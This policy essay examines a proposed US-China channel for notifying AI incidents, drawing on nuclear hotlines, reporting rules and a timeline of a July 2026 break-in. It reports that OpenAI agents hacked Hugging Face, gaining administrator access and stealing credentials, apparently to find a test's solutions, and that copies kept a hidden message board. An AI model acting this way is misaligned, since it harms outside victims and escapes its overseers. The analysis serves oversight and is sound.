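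In 1987 Washington and Moscow agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, round-the-clock offices that exchange notices of missile launches and other events in fixed formats. Under the New START arms treaty alone, the two countries exchanged more than 25,000 notices before Russia suspended its participation in 2023. They extended the link to cyber incidents in 2013, and the Obama administration used it in October 2016 to warn Moscow against interfering in the presidential election. Moscow received the warning, but it is hard to tell whether it changed anything.

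American calls to Beijing have a worse record. In April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, which made an emergency landing on Hainan island. The American ambassador spent hours trying to find a Chinese official who would talk to him. The two defense ministries opened a telephone link in 2008, but in 2021 Kurt Campbell, then the top White House official for Asia, complained that hotlines to Beijing had rung in empty rooms. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a call and his Chinese counterpart refused. A 2015 cybercrime agreement also included a hotline, and officials rehearsed with a hypothetical case the next year, but the talks supporting it lapsed after 2017.

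In 2001 and 2023, Chinese officials either lacked permission to speak or had leaders who wanted to show their anger, so better equipment would not have helped. An AI line could fail for the same reasons, especially if the incident looked like an American attack. Frequent use would make silence less likely. The operators of the Moscow hotline sent test messages every hour. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking".

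The nuclear precedents are less helpful on how a government learns of an accident. Governments own their nuclear weapons and would expect to know within minutes if a missile left its silo. Companies own most advanced AI models, so a government may not know there is an accident to report until a company tells it.

### Which incidents would count?

Bessent first described the idea on September 20 and limited it to incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). Five days later, the White House left out that limit and did not define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). In November, Bessent spoke of serious incidents involving a country's own models, Newsroom America reported. Chinese officials have given no threshold. Xinhua's *Urgent*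 (2026) refers to "AI-related incidents", which could cover anything from an escaped agent to fraud using a fake voice.

Bessent told Axios that the September talks had covered both uncontrolled agents and "non-state actors" who might use AI for cyber or biological threats. An escaped agent is usually easy to link to a country, since some lab was running it. Crimes committed with open-weight models are harder to link to one. If a gang in a third country downloaded Kimi, a Chinese model, removed its safeguards and attacked an American hospital, the hospital would know first and Beijing might know nothing about the attack. Requiring each country to report incidents involving its own models would therefore achieve little in such cases.

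Bessent's own example has a similar problem. He said a Chinese Kimi model had sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic, an American company, and that this had helped convince Beijing of the technology's power. Under Bessent's November description, Beijing would have had to warn Washington about a leak that harmed China, even though Anthropic was better placed to notice it.

Two older agreements specify more clearly when governments must report an incident. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could lead to nuclear war. Because this includes unexplained incidents, a government must report one even before it understands what happened. After the Soviet Union initially kept quiet about the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, countries adopted a convention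 that requires notice of nuclear accidents whose radiation may cross a border and endanger people elsewhere.

A cross-border reporting rule would suit AI agents well. Each government would report any agent from its country that had entered, or might have entered, computers in the other. A rule based on damage would miss cases that do little harm but could cause a serious political dispute. EconoTimes reports that an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics in June 2026, and that OpenAI found no evidence of access to individual patients' records. If the same thing had happened to a Chinese ministry, Beijing would surely have wanted an explanation, however little the model had read. The US-China channel does not include Australia, but George Chen of the Asia Group told the Associated Press that other countries may follow the US-China example.

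### Who would send and answer the messages?

Neither government has named an office to run the channel. Bessent has been the American spokesman for it, but the Treasury does not test models. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists CAISI, the NSA, the Treasury, the State Department and several other American bodies that could each contribute. It describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where the people who know most about testing models often lack political authority and those with authority often cannot evaluate a frontier model.

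China has a similar number of candidates. Its science ministry, economic planning agency, internet regulator and industry ministry played supporting roles in the earlier official AI dialogue, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Quartz (2026) reported that in July 2026 Beijing was still deciding which ministries to send to the new talks and wanted technical rather than political discussions.

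In an emergency, a diplomat who receives an alert may not understand that an AI agent has stolen administrator credentials, and an engineer who does understand may not be authorized to reply. Each country would need a duty officer who can reach both a technical expert and a senior official within minutes. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers partly avoid this problem because their staff pass on notices whose wording the governments have already agreed on. Standard wording works for missile launches because they resemble one another much more than AI incidents do.

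### How fast would a warning travel, and what would it contain?

Bessent wants alerts to be prompt but has given no deadline, and China has published none either. A deadline for governments would have little effect unless companies also had a deadline to report to them. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 give most network operators four hours to report a fairly serious cybersecurity incident to the authorities, and operators of critical infrastructure one hour. But these rules concern attacks on a company's own network, so they might not cover a Chinese lab whose model had attacked someone else's network.

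American labs have more freedom. Bessent told Axios that people at the labs have to accept responsibility, although the administration reserves the right to intervene. California's 2025 law SB 53 gives large developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Losing control of a model counts as such an incident only if someone has died or suffered bodily injury, so the attack on Hugging Face would probably not have qualified on that ground.

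Officials in both countries have also left open what a message would contain. The Chernobyl convention is a good starting point. Under it, countries report the time, place and nature of an accident, its assumed cause and its likely development. An AI version might include which model was involved, which systems it entered, which internet addresses it used and whether it was still running. The receiving country could then search its own networks without learning anything about the model's weights or training. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, cited by EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but warns that distrust could hinder even that.

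The description of the flaw that an agent exploited is the most useful and most dangerous part of a warning, because the receiver could use it to repair its own systems or to attack others that still have the flaw. One solution is to send the addresses and stolen account names immediately and withhold the description until the software's maker has fixed the flaw.

### What could the receiver do with a warning?

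Sending an alert about one's own model is partly an admission of fault, which the other country could use. Some Trump administration officials already wanted to ban American companies from using Chinese models, and a Chinese warning about Kimi would give them a new argument. Beijing could publicize an American warning as proof that American labs are reckless. Neither government has promised to keep alerts secret or to refrain from sanctions after receiving one.

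A promise of that kind would be impossible to enforce, but a government that abused one alert could expect not to receive the next. The sender also has a selfish reason to warn the receiver, which may suspect a deliberate attack if it discovers the agent on its own. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarized by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that the two countries lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond.

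Rehearsals would help with this more than written rules. AI Safety in China reports that Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University has recommended shared terminology and joint or parallel exercises based on invented incidents. Officials could then discover that they disagree about what an alert means before they receive a real one. However, the US government may have little tolerance for shared rules. Stan reported that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios responded to the September agreement by writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". An agreed format for alerts falls far short of global governance, but he might see binding reporting duties for labs as a form of it.

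The American side kept chip export controls out of the incident channel, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). This gives the channel one advantage over broader proposals, since it doesn't have to wait for the two countries to settle their hardest dispute.

### The Hugging Face break-in as a test case

The table shows a hypothetical timeline in which the channel already existed in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Times are counted from the day the agents uploaded their doctored dataset and, after the first 13 hours, are rounded to whole days.

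| Hours elapsed | What happened | Who knew that OpenAI's models were responsible | Where the channel's public rules give no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (July 11) | Agents upload the dataset | Nobody | Would their takeover of another company's application two days earlier have counted? |
| Under 13 | Agents gain administrator-level access | Nobody | Does the level of access make an incident serious, or only the damage? |
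| 48 (July 13) | Agents have run code on 41 production servers | Nobody | Does Beijing get a warning when the known victims are American? |
| 120 (July 16) | Hugging Face discloses an attack by unknown agents | Nobody | Can one government ask the other whether the agents came from its labs? |
| 144 (July 17) | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer | Nobody | Must Washington question American labs about an attack of unknown origin? |
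| 192 (July 19) | An alarm goes off inside OpenAI | Nobody for certain | Must a lab report a suspicion? |
| 216 (July 20) | OpenAI finds the stolen credentials, and Hugging Face recognizes them | The two companies | How soon must OpenAI tell Washington, and Washington tell Beijing? |
| 240 (July 21) | OpenAI announces its role | Everyone | What should an alert add to a public announcement? |

The channel would have done little in this case. However fast it was, OpenAI had nothing to report for the first 216 hours. OpenAI went public about a day later, so a private alert would have told Chinese officials of its role at most a day before they could have read about it in the news. The alert could still have contained more detail than the first public announcement, since OpenAI didn't publish its full account until a month later.

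The outcome changes if the victim is Chinese. Suppose the agents had expected to find the test's solutions on ModelScope, Alibaba's counterpart to Hugging Face, and events had followed the same timetable. By hour 120, Alibaba would have known that AI agents were attacking it, perhaps from servers in the United States. If it then took the four hours that Chinese rules allow for reporting the attack, Chinese officials would have known by hour 124. American officials could not have known whose agents they were until hour 216. For 92 hours, or almost four days, Chinese officials would have known of an attack, perhaps from American servers, while American officials truthfully said they knew nothing about it.

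An alert system of the kind Bessent describes would have produced no warning in all that time, because it relies on a government to report incidents involving its own models. A question from Beijing would have been far more useful, because Washington could have passed Alibaba's list of suspicious addresses to the American labs, and OpenAI might have recognized them within hours. Even the reply "we don't know yet, but we are checking" would have given Beijing a reason to wait, if Beijing believed it. Neither government has said whether the channel would carry questions as well as warnings.

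### How does the channel compare with peer review?

| | Incident channel | Musk's peer review |
|---|---|---|
| Who communicates | Governments | Labs, which may later involve a government or the public |
| When | After an incident | Before a release |
| What they exchange | Warnings | Access to a model, and test findings |
| Models covered | Any model in a serious incident, apparently including unreleased ones | Frontier models that a lab is about to release |
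| Main cost | Embarrassment, and possibly sanctions | Delay, and the risk that a competitor copies the model |
| If someone breaks the rules | No announced penalty | Competitors raise the alarm |
| Status in early December 2026 | Agreed, with no published procedure | A proposal without a known participant |

Peer review could find a fault that has not yet hurt anyone. British and American testers, for example, found that Kimi K3's safeguards were weak without waiting for a criminal to exploit them. The incident channel would not require anyone to report weak safeguards until somebody had used them to cause serious trouble.

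The channel could cover incidents involving models that Musk's reviewers would never see, such as the research prototype that caused most of the damage at Hugging Face. It could also cover problems that arise months after a model passes a review, when a customer connects it to new tools or thousands of copies begin to work together.

Some dangers would go unnoticed under both the incident channel and Musk's proposal. While OpenAI's agents were building their message board in May and June, no outsider had suffered serious harm, so there would have been nothing to report through the channel, and Musk's reviewers would not have been inside the company. Outside evaluators working within the lab, as Amodei proposes, would have had the best chance of noticing the message board.

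The incident channel would require much less of each country than Musk's proposal. A government could still do harm by sending a false or late alert, but it would get no access to the other country's models and could not copy them. That makes the channel easier to accept. It is also a weaker check, because each government would depend on what the other chose to report, whereas under Musk's proposal a rival lab could run its own tests and contradict the developer.

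The two ideas would work better together. If DeepSeek found a dangerous fault in an unreleased American model and OpenAI or Anthropic ignored its warning, Beijing could raise the matter with Washington through the channel. Musk did not explain in July how a Chinese lab's concerns would reach the American government, and the channel would provide a way. Alerts could also improve the reviews. After an incident like July's, reviewers would know to check whether copies of a model leave messages for each other.

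### Could the channel bring the labs into contact?

In July, OpenAI and Hugging Face identified the culprit by comparing stolen credentials, without government help. If the victim had been Alibaba, its engineers would have needed to make the same comparison with OpenAI's, and relaying messages through officials would have slowed them down. The channel could therefore lead labs to contact each other directly out of practical need, probably starting with a list of security staff whom each lab can call after an alert.

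The channel has a precedent in computer security, where incident response teams from governments and companies around the world, including Chinese ones, have exchanged warnings for decades through an association called FIRST. But FIRST suspended the Chinese company Huawei in 2019 because of US export rules, so the disputes that obstruct peer review can also disrupt such contacts.

China may add its own restrictions. Its commerce and science ministries have proposed export controls on 23 more AI-related technologies, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). The ministries say they want to prevent AI technology from escaping control while allowing normal international exchanges. Depending on the final wording, a Chinese engineer who explains to an American lab why an agent misbehaved might be taking part in a normal exchange or violating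 the controls. The two governments could remove the doubt by listing in advance what labs may tell each other during an incident, such as addresses, times and stolen account names.

Calls of that kind would be much narrower than peer review, since neither lab would test the other's model. But they would let engineers find out whether their counterparts answer quickly and truthfully, which Musk's plan takes for granted. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, recommends practical cooperation alongside competition, and working together on a shared incident would fit that description. The governments would have to allow the calls, though, and by early December neither had publicly given the labs any role in the channel.
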